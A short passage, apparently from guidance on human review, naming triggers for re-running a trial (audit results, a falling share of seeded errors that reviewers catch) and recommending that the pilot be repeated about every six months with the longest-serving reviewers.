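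Audit results or a fall in the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch can also trigger a trial. Even if nothing on the list happens, the organisation should repeat the pilot on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, with the reviewers who have used the tool longest.
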